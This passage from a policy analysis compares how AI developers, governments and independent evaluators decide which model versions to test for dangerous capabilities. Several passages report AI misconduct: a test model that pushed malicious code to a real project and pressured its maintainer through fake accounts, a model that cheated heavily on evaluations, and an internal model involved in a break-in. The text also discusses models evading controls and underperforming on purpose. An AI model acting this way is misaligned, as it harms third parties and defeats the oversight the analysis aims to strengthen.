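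OpenAI could have read its framework as covering the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in or as leaving it out, depending largely on how it interpreted "deployment". The first example in the testing scope did not apply because OpenAI never planned to release the model. The second would apply only if the model was a substantial advance, and it was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework also requires safeguards against misaligned models before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, but it does not specify whether a test run with hundreds of agents counts as deployment.

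The same incident exposed a gap in the instructions for testers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models' safeguards had been reduced "to allow for full testing of cyber risks". The framework's section on evaluation calls for such a version but has no instructions for containing it. OpenAI had already warned elsewhere in the framework that highly capable models might get past isolation and monitoring. The testing instructions would have been safer if they had required stronger containment whenever testers remove refusals.

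### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current law.

The newer framework covers the models those laws cover. It applies to models OpenAI has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model gets around human oversight. A dangerous internal model that showed no sign of evading oversight might therefore fall outside it, although the *Preparedness Framework* could still apply.

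Before deployment, models go through automated tests, and certain scores, set in advance, indicate that a model may have reached a higher risk tier. Expert tests and other evidence can then confirm or correct the result. OpenAI says that, as a precaution, it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. The document has no rule on whether testers should remove refusals, or on fine-tuning by customers or attackers. From this document alone, a reader could not tell whether a low score came from a helpful-only model or from the released system.

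The two frameworks also define severe harm differently. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework's definition includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Despite this lower bar, its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons is almost word for word the older framework's High threshold. A model that could help cause a smaller disaster but is below High would not reach that tier.

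For harmful manipulation, OpenAI considers monitoring after release more useful than testing before it. This is reasonable for coordinated campaigns, which may be visible only across many accounts. But monitoring gives no warning before release, and a developer can't monitor how others use an open-weight model once they run it themselves. Anthropic's tests of helpful-only models on influence campaigns show that some evidence is available before release.

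The *Frontier Governance Framework* is more specific about what happens after release. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Examples include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a riskier use of the model in OpenAI's systems, and a serious incident.

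OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code of practice. The first exception requires evidence that capabilities have stayed about the same. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests to check this, such as when it releases an updated model, but it does not commit to running them after every update. The second exception means OpenAI does not have to write two reports in quick succession, but customers may keep using the older model after the new one comes out.

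### Anthropic's Risk Reports

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had numerical triggers for a new assessment. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, is organized around Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a coverage date and assesses the risk that remains after safeguards.

A report covers every publicly deployed model. An internal model has to meet a two-part test:

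1. It could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment (in which an AI system with access to important assets might carry out sabotage) or from automated research.
2. Those risks significantly exceed the risks from models that an earlier Risk Report covered.

At a minimum, Anthropic will include any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This fixed requirement is useful in an otherwise flexible test because it depends on how staff use the model rather than on a contested score.

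An internal model that was much better at designing biological weapons, but no better at autonomous work, would not meet the criterion. Anthropic may have left this case out because the public can't ask an internal model for help. But outsiders might steal the model, and people outside the company sometimes get access before release.

The policy also doesn't define "publicly deployed". Claude Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users but not to everyone, so it may or may not count. Anthropic published a system card for it anyway, so the ambiguity did not matter in that case. It is also unclear whether a model that only outside contractors use would count.

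Two rules in the policy set a 30-day limit. Under the first, the coverage date of a regular Risk Report can be no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this allowance in July so that staff would not have to rush very recent changes into a report.

The first Risk Report to cover a model released just after the coverage date can therefore come out months later. Suppose the coverage date is January 1 and the report comes out on January 31. That report does not have to cover a model released on January 2. If Anthropic then takes the full six months, the next report comes out on July 31, almost seven months after the model's release. A system card would normally appear sooner, and Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis for a significantly more capable model when it deploys the model publicly.

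The other 30-day rule covers internal models between reports. After Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any model it has publicly analyzed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days run from the determination rather than from the model's first use, and the policy sets no deadline for making the determination. If staff begin using a model on March 1 and the company reaches its conclusion on April 20, the analysis is due by May 20, which is 80 days after use began. At the growth rate of 4 points a month in the earlier example, scores would rise by more than 10 points in that time.

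Anthropic still compares a model with earlier ones whose risks it has analyzed, so several small, unanalyzed updates can add up to a significant change. But it no longer defines a significant change as a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements.

Anthropic's policy has also dropped detail about the tests. The 2025 version, which METR counted among the frameworks that cover elicitation, required testers to match the efforts they expected from attackers. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk, including through capability tests, but doesn't specify whether refusals should be on or off. Anthropic mentions modified and stolen weights in its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following on its own. The policy has no rule for testing what customers could do with fine-tuning.

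### The main rules side by side

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All public models, and internal ones with significantly greater misalignment or research risks | Deployments that might reach a threshold not already addressed, including some internal agents | Released models covered by California or EU law, and some internal ones |
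| Time of testing | No fixed point; Risk Reports every 3 to 6 months | Before deployment, and at a chosen checkpoint in development if forecasts justify it | Before deployment; may also test during development and afterwards |
| Safeguards on or off | No rule for capability tests; reports assess the risk left after safeguards | Almost no refusals in capability tests; separate assessment of safeguards | No rule on refusals; also assesses safeguards |
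| Fine-tuning by others | No testing rule; industry recommendations mention modified weights | Fine-tune if releasing the weights; offering fine-tuning can bring a model back into scope | No rule |
| Trigger for new work | A significantly more capable public model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks | A significant change in deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain in capability | For EU models, loss of the basis for accepting the risk; a decision on updating every 6 months |

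In Anthropic's column, the triggers lead to a new published analysis, which may not include new tests. A reporting schedule is weaker than a testing schedule because a company can meet a reporting deadline by reinterpreting old results.

To see the differences, suppose a company begins using a model internally in March, releases it in June, lets customers fine-tune it in August, and gives it more post-training in October.

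In March, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would apply if the model was substantially better as an agent. Anthropic's policy would apply if the model's misalignment or research risks were significantly greater than before. If the new model was only somewhat better than the last, the company could conclude under either policy that it did not yet have to act.

All three documents would cover the June release if the model met the legal definitions. Only the *Preparedness Framework* has an explicit rule about refusals, so a reader could predict only from that document that the company would test a low-refusal version.

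The August change would not alter the model's weights. OpenAI's framework lists this kind of change as a possible reason for new reports. Anthropic's policy would not require an extra analysis for the change alone, because the model would be no more capable than before. The next Risk Report would have to discuss the change only if it counted as a noteworthy change in how Anthropic manages risk.

Whether the model needed a new capability test in October would depend on how much the training had improved it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses this most directly, because it lists further post-training as a possible reason to update a report. None of the three frameworks sets a number of points, an amount of training or a kind of data that would always require a new test.

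### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Among the other large developers, short phrases often decide what the company has to test. The wording and answers in this table come from METR's comparison of December 2025:

| Company | Deciding phrase | Covers full elicitation | Covers time of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "absent mitigation measures" | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | "uniquely enable" | Yes | Yes |
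| Microsoft | "does not respond to queries" | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | "When evaluations demonstrate" | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | "may utilize" | No | No |

Google DeepMind's phrase is part of its definition of a critical capability level, the point at which a model or system could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing were done to reduce that risk. This makes the unprotected model the natural one to test. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April as version 3.1, keeps the idea of a level that is dangerous without additional protection. *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's web page about the policy, promises to detect such levels "throughout the model lifecycle". That covers more than testing before release, but it does not specify which checkpoint to test. The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered the new version an improvement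 overall but criticized its continued reliance on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

Microsoft's lowest risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons includes a model that does not respond to questions about such attacks. A model that refuses every question would fit that description even if it were able to answer them all, so the wording could lead testers to use the wrong version. METR lists Microsoft among the companies that intend to bring out a model's full capabilities. The definition is sound if Microsoft's testers remove refusals first, but otherwise they would mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability.

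Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so whether a model meets a threshold depends partly on which other models are available. Consistent with this, Meta's assessment of Code World Model relied on comparisons with existing open models. A model could also move below the threshold because a competitor released an equally dangerous one. Although METR credits Meta with covering full elicitation, Meta did not fine-tune Code World Model to add dangerous skills. A general promise about elicitation can therefore leave out the testing that matters most for open-weight models.

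According to a sentence METR quotes from Amazon's framework, Amazon applies safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes applied them when tests could not rule this out. The difference matters most if the tested version is weak. If tests do not show that an unfinished checkpoint has crossed the threshold, Amazon's rule would not trigger safeguards. A company that had to rule out the danger first would need to explain why the finished model could not do better.

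xAI's framework describes measures that the company "may utilize", and it relies more on numerical benchmark scores than most. A score threshold looks precise, but it has little meaning unless the company also fixes the version, the safeguards and the number of tries. Without those details, the same 20% limit could apply to a model that refuses most questions or to one that answers them all.

### Comparing the wording with practice

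Companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require. xAI tested a near-final checkpoint of Grok 4 Fast with safeguards removed and disclosed this in the model card. Anthropic has tested several snapshots of its models, including helpful-only ones, although version 3.4 of its framework would allow it to test fewer. OpenAI publicly disclosed Astra's possible Critical capability within a day, although its *Preparedness Framework* requires publication only for major deployments.

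These examples are a reason not to judge a company's testing by its framework alone. But a company can drop a good practice that no rule requires without having to announce it. Anthropic, for example, could test only the released version of its next model without breaking its policy, even though that would be a substantial change in its method.

OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is a better example of a company acting on a commitment. The *Preparedness Framework* had named fine-tuning as a suitable test for models with public weights, and four months later OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss. An outsider could have noticed if the company had skipped the test.

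Checking whether a company kept its commitment is harder when the report doesn't identify the tested version. Under the STREAM reporting standard, reports should give the exact version, the active safeguards and details of elicitation. Reed and colleagues found the elicitation details incomplete in all three reports they checked. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a company followed a rule such as OpenAI's on using the best available scaffolds.

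Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits in its framework to naming the checkpoint that produced each score. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations in each category and its reasons for deploying the model. Anthropic promises results for every model that a Risk Report covers, but it can analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Grouping is sensible for products with identical weights, but grouping successive snapshots could hide differences that a reader needs to see.

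A statement of the version tested can be short. For example, "Checkpoint of May 3, refusals removed, filters off, web search on, three more weeks of reinforcement learning before release" would answer most of the questions and let readers see when a new test was due.

### How much flexibility companies need

Anthropic has the best-documented case for flexible rules, because it tried stricter ones first. Its early policy required tests every three months, set aside 1% of computation for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before a model reached a dangerous level. In a 2024 review still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) listed several ways it had fallen short. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step. In one subject, Anthropic did not design the tests to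 establish the sixfold buffer, because it had no method for predicting the buffer with confidence.

The company concluded that the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. This is a fair argument against rigid schedules, since a team with a fixed deadline may run a weak test when a better one would take another week. Fixed tests also go out of date. A framework that named a particular hacking benchmark in 2025 might have been useless for Astra, which scored 100% on one of OpenAI's hacking benchmarks.

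But the problems in Anthropic's review concerned schedules, tasks, elicitation and forecasts, not the need to identify the version it tested. A company may need to replace its biology test twice a year, but it can still record which checkpoint it tested and whether refusals were turned on. The argument for flexible tests therefore does little to justify vague rules about the tested version.

A precise rule can still specify the wrong version. If companies had to test "the model as released", refusals would lower the scores. If they had to run every expert test on the final checkpoint, this would delay each release by weeks, and they might respond by using fewer experts. It would be better to let the company choose the version for its expert tests, provided it names that version, lists later changes and repeats the automated tests on the release candidate. These conditions would allow new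 methods while making it harder to pass off an old result as a current one.

Companies might object that such details would reveal how they train their models. Anthropic allows itself to remove technical details from its public reports for this reason. But a date and a general description of later training would reveal little, and a company could give the remaining details to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement.

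Frequent revisions also weaken the case for vague wording. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind published four in just under two years. A company that can change its rules this often can make them specific and amend any that turn out badly. Anthropic records each amendment with a reason, so outsiders can judge whether the change was justified. Outsiders usually have no such record when staff decide that an update is not "significant".

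A company could amend a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it. A notice period would help, because critics could respond before the change took effect. Anthropic currently promises to publish a new version of its framework on or before the date it takes effect, which may give no notice.

Because the frameworks' wording is flexible, it also matters who interprets it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is in scope, and company leaders can reject its recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve it if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those from other developers. Company leaders know their models better than anyone outside, but they also have a commercial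 interest in releasing them. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. National regulation could provide for this, and in the shorter run independent bodies could review the arguments under voluntary arrangements.

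## What government and independent testers are given

Outside testers can test only the versions of a model that a company lets them use. In the United States and Britain, companies give government testers access voluntarily, and the terms are mostly private. Independent testers often reveal more about what they received, and some negotiate the right to do so.

### The US testing agreements

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then a new part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill,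 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*), so the latest name doesn't indicate that the testing has changed.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. It also states that "developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards".

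This is good evidence that CAISI often tests models whose refusals and filters are less likely to hide their abilities. But "frequently" could mean 15 of the 40 evaluations or 35, and it doesn't show that CAISI is entitled to such models. NIST does not identify the developers, so the sentence may apply more to OpenAI and Anthropic than to the three companies in the announcement. NIST also doesn't say which checkpoints CAISI receives or whether it can fine-tune them.

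NIST's phrase "reduced or removed" covers versions of a model that could score very differently. In the earlier invented example, the helpful-only model scored 63%, just above the 60% threshold. A version with reduced safeguards that still refused three questions in ten would score 0.7 × 63%, or about 44%. If the government received only that version's score, it would not learn that the model had crossed the threshold.

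Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* made the practice sound firmer by reporting that CAISI "will study" models with reduced or removed safeguards. It also described the renegotiated agreements as earlier ones with the same three companies. NIST refers only to "previously announced partnerships", and the partnerships announced in 2024 were with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's announcement does not make clear whether all five companies now have the same terms.

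NIST did not include the text of the agreements. It says they support tests in classified environments and are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. That flexibility might let CAISI ask for a new kind of version without renegotiating, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer could refuse.

Published test reports could answer some of these questions. For example, CAISI and the UK institute disclosed in their assessment of Kimi K3 that testers had turned off the system-level safeguards on the closed US models. But the center has since stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The center had no permanent leader, and its $10 million annual budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House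 had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that this could alter or mute the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more money and influence. Outsiders will have little evidence either way unless the center starts publishing again.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The law firm's summary in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains how it works. Federal agencies had until August 1 to develop classified tests of these abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers may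 then:

- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order explicitly does not authorize a licensing requirement.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by its deadline. But Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and probably on October 9, when the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards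 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that "covered frontier model" had no public definition and that there were no established criteria for trusted partners.

The Federation of American Scientists also objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch the agency's mistakes. The Federation proposed using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, though another layer of review would take time.

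There are good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. Classified tests can draw on software flaws that the public doesn't know about, and developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. But the government could publish a rule that testers must receive a version without refusals, because the rule would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

### Which version the 30 days capture

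The government's 30-day access period ends before the model reaches trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a limited release to those partners next, instead of an immediate broad release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) leaves out this stage and describes the order as a request for previews before public release.

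The government will therefore probably receive a release candidate or a snapshot close to it. But the developer can keep training the model while the government tests it and the partners use it. Suppose the government receives a model on March 1, the partners on March 31, and the public on May 15. If its scores rise by 4 points a month, the public version will score about 10 points higher than the one the government received. Neither law firm's summary of the order mentions a repeat test or a rule on whether safeguards should be on or off.

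Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days, which might be enough for automated tests but not for experts to design new ones.

The access period comes too late to cover the risks of internal use. The OpenAI research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, had no release date to count back 30 days from. The government could learn about such a model earlier if the developer asked whether it qualified, but the developer doesn't have to ask. The order's tests also cover only hacking. A model that was dangerous in biology but unremarkable at hacking would not qualify, although the center could still test it under its agreements with companies.

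### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute also depends on voluntary access, and some of the best information about that access comes from companies. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. It named the UK and US institutes among the organizations it worked with. Testers who get early checkpoints have more time to work, and they can then use the final candidates to check whether their findings still hold.

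*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US institutes deeper access for testing safeguards, including several versions of their classifiers and details of how the safeguards work and where they are weak.

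The institute has published work on Kimi K3, Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's o1, which it tested with its US counterpart before the model's release in 2024. The Mythos 5 test became public because, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

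iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* described the tested model as having no safety filters. That could mean the ordinary weights with the filters off, which would still refuse some requests, or a helpful-only version.

Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving the UK AI Security Institute early access, the first time it had left the institute out of its tests before release. Later that month, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, described the likely reason. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models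 with partners.

That concern is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. But it kept the model from an experienced tester with a much larger budget than the US center's. The institute could presumably still use the public version, Fable 5.1, though that version's filters would have made it a poor substitute for measuring hacking ability.

Testing in sequence also takes longer. If the US government used its full 30 days and the UK institute then took 20 business days, or four weeks, the two tests would last about 58 days, compared with 30 if they ran at the same time. A company in a hurry to release its model would have a strong incentive to shorten the second test or leave it until after the launch.

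The administration has apparently dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites an October 11 report in the Telegraph that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters by publication, so the evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the original request, which a British official had confirmed to Bloomberg.

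### METR's access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Independent testers can be much more specific about what they received. METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol for its June evaluation, and to a "railfree" version that apparently lacked the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw reasoning, which helps testers tell whether a model refused a task, failed on purpose, or wasn't able to do it.

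Even with suitable versions, METR could not get a reliable measurement. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours |
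| Discard those attempts | 71 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

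In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff deeper access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. This access helps with choosing which version to test, because someone who can examine internal data and talk to staff may learn of a more capable snapshot that the company did not offer for testing. An outsider with only a login to one model could not know that the snapshot existed.

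The access also lets METR examine how the company uses its models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers internal incidents, whether agents could do serious harm without the company catching them, and how much AI is speeding up research. Testers can't fully assess any of these by testing a single checkpoint. But the public may not see the most informative evidence, as METR's study of Anthropic's research pace showed.

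### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The Hugging Face break-in strengthened the case for having outside testers work inside companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident because it began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive or work against their developers, also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

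On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on differing terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether models try to subvert the company's controls during training, tests and internal use, and whether training encourages this. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

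Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter pilot. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how OpenAI tests for behavior such as deception. They will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

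Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, so the public will learn least about the kind of model that did most of the damage in July. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information, though Transluce may disclose whether this affected its conclusions. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, so someone outside the company's management will see what the public version omits.

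These terms are narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasted the pilot with Altman's pledge of "employee level" access, and Transluce said its access was not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not met the pledge.

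The Apollo and Transluce pilots also examine how models behave more than what they could help someone do. They may show whether an internal model hides its actions, but they would not replace a biology or hacking test on a version without safeguards.

### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that companies and testers can describe their arrangements in the same terms. Each level includes everything in the one before:

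| Level | Access to the model | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the model's reasoning, and filters that testers can switch off | At least 20 business days | Small updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, and the probability it gives each one | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
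| 3 | Full access to the model's internal activity, and training with custom goals | More than 20 business days | Exceptional gains, or release decisions that depend on the tests |

The lowest level of access includes checkpoints and helpful-only versions, so by this standard the access that developers "frequently" give CAISI should be routine. METR had much of that level's model access for GPT-5.6 Sol, since it could use a final checkpoint, a version apparently without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning.

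Fine-tuning is the most important addition at the second level because it lets outsiders estimate what a customer or thief could turn a model into. Without it, they could not repeat OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss on a closed model. The probabilities help testers detect rare dangerous answers. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who asks 300 times has about a 74% chance of never seeing it (0.999^300), but with the probabilities the tester can see the risk directly. The probabilities are less useful for long answers, because there are many ways to write the same correct protocol.

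The third level could reveal abilities that a model hides from ordinary tests. Testers have used this kind of access on open models, but as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside testers who had tried it on a closed one. They thought companies could provide the second level. The levels also reflect how they interpret "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice, and they acknowledge that others may read the code differently.

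### Security, trade secrets and delay

Deeper access creates more ways for information to leak. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own computers, recording what testers do and ending access automatically.

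Their January paper focuses on leaks and misuse by people. The UK institute's incident in July showed that a model can also attack outsiders while honest testers are using it. A log of the testers' actions would not have prevented that. The institute has since improved its isolation and monitoring, and a company should check both before handing over a model without safeguards. These precautions matter most for hacking tests that give the model tools. Asking a helpful-only model biology questions without tools carries much less risk of this kind.

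Companies also have good reason to protect trade secrets, especially from testers who work with several competitors. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. But as with companies' own reports, trade secrets are a weak reason to stop testers from publishing the date of a checkpoint or the state of its safeguards.

Delays can affect both the release and the report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a jailbreak that others could copy, but there is less reason to delay a finding that a model has a dangerous ability, particularly if customers are already using the model.

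A longer test can also cover the wrong version. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day test that the results no longer fit the one released. As suggested earlier for companies' own tests, outside experts could start on an early checkpoint, then spend a few days repeating the quicker tests on the release candidate. If the repeat scores are much higher, the developer can postpone the release while the experts look again.

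## What the EU code of practice and US state laws require

Most arrangements that give outsiders access to models are voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York have laws on severe risks from advanced AI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and a code of practice describes which versions to test and how. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave those choices to the largest developers, which must publish their own testing rules and follow them.

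### Testing under the EU code

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. In a statement on ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, the code's drafters said they wrote its safety rules for only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the threshold might soon be out of date.

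Signing the code is voluntary. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. For companies that sign, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out two levels of testing. During development and after release, the developer runs lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points it has chosen in advance. These can depend on time, training computation, the stage of development or who has access. Before putting the model on the EU market, the developer must complete a full risk assessment with much more rigorous tests.

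The chapter also requires testers to elicit at least as much capability as realistic attackers could, using methods such as better scaffolds, more computation per answer and fine-tuning. A test without fine-tuning would therefore be hard to defend if the developer plans to publish the weights. Testers must also try to prevent the model from underperforming on purpose.

Outside evaluators must have access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model "if it exists". The words "if it exists" weaken the rule, because developers often have to build a helpful-only model specially. A company that never built one could offer its ordinary model with the filters off, which would still refuse requests it was trained to refuse.

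A developer can skip some of this work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has good reason to consider acceptable. It has to meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- It knows of no other difference between the models, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that would raise the risk.

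The second condition is stricter than OpenAI's argument for gpt-oss-safeguard, which included no new biology or hacking scores. But a benchmark with too few questions could still miss a real gain in capability.

### When a modified model has a new provider

The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) deal with people who modify someone else's model. Such a person becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains, the guidelines use computation as an indicator of this. If the original training took C operations and the modification takes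 M, the modifier becomes a provider when

M > C / 3

Suppose a company publishes a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The limit is then 2 × 10²⁵. An attacker with $1 million, the minimum budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, could rent about 500,000 chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that comes to

500,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

This is 1.2% of the original computation. The attacker would have to spend about $28 million to become a provider, although removing a model's refusals can take far less training.

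Developers often keep their training computation secret. If a modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training computation, the guidelines instead use a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk. Reaching that limit would still cost about $4.6 million in this example.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the high limit supports innovation because most people who fine-tune a model will have no duties as providers. That is sensible for a small business adapting a model to its own documents, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger. The limit also seems to apply to each modifier separately. If five people in turn each add 10% of the original training, the final model has had 50% more training than the original, but none of them has passed the limit.

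The limit doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), everything the developer builds from the same large pretraining run, before or after release, counts as one model. The developer therefore can't avoid its duties by calling a new version a small modification, and it can't treat that version as a separate model.

### What California and New York require

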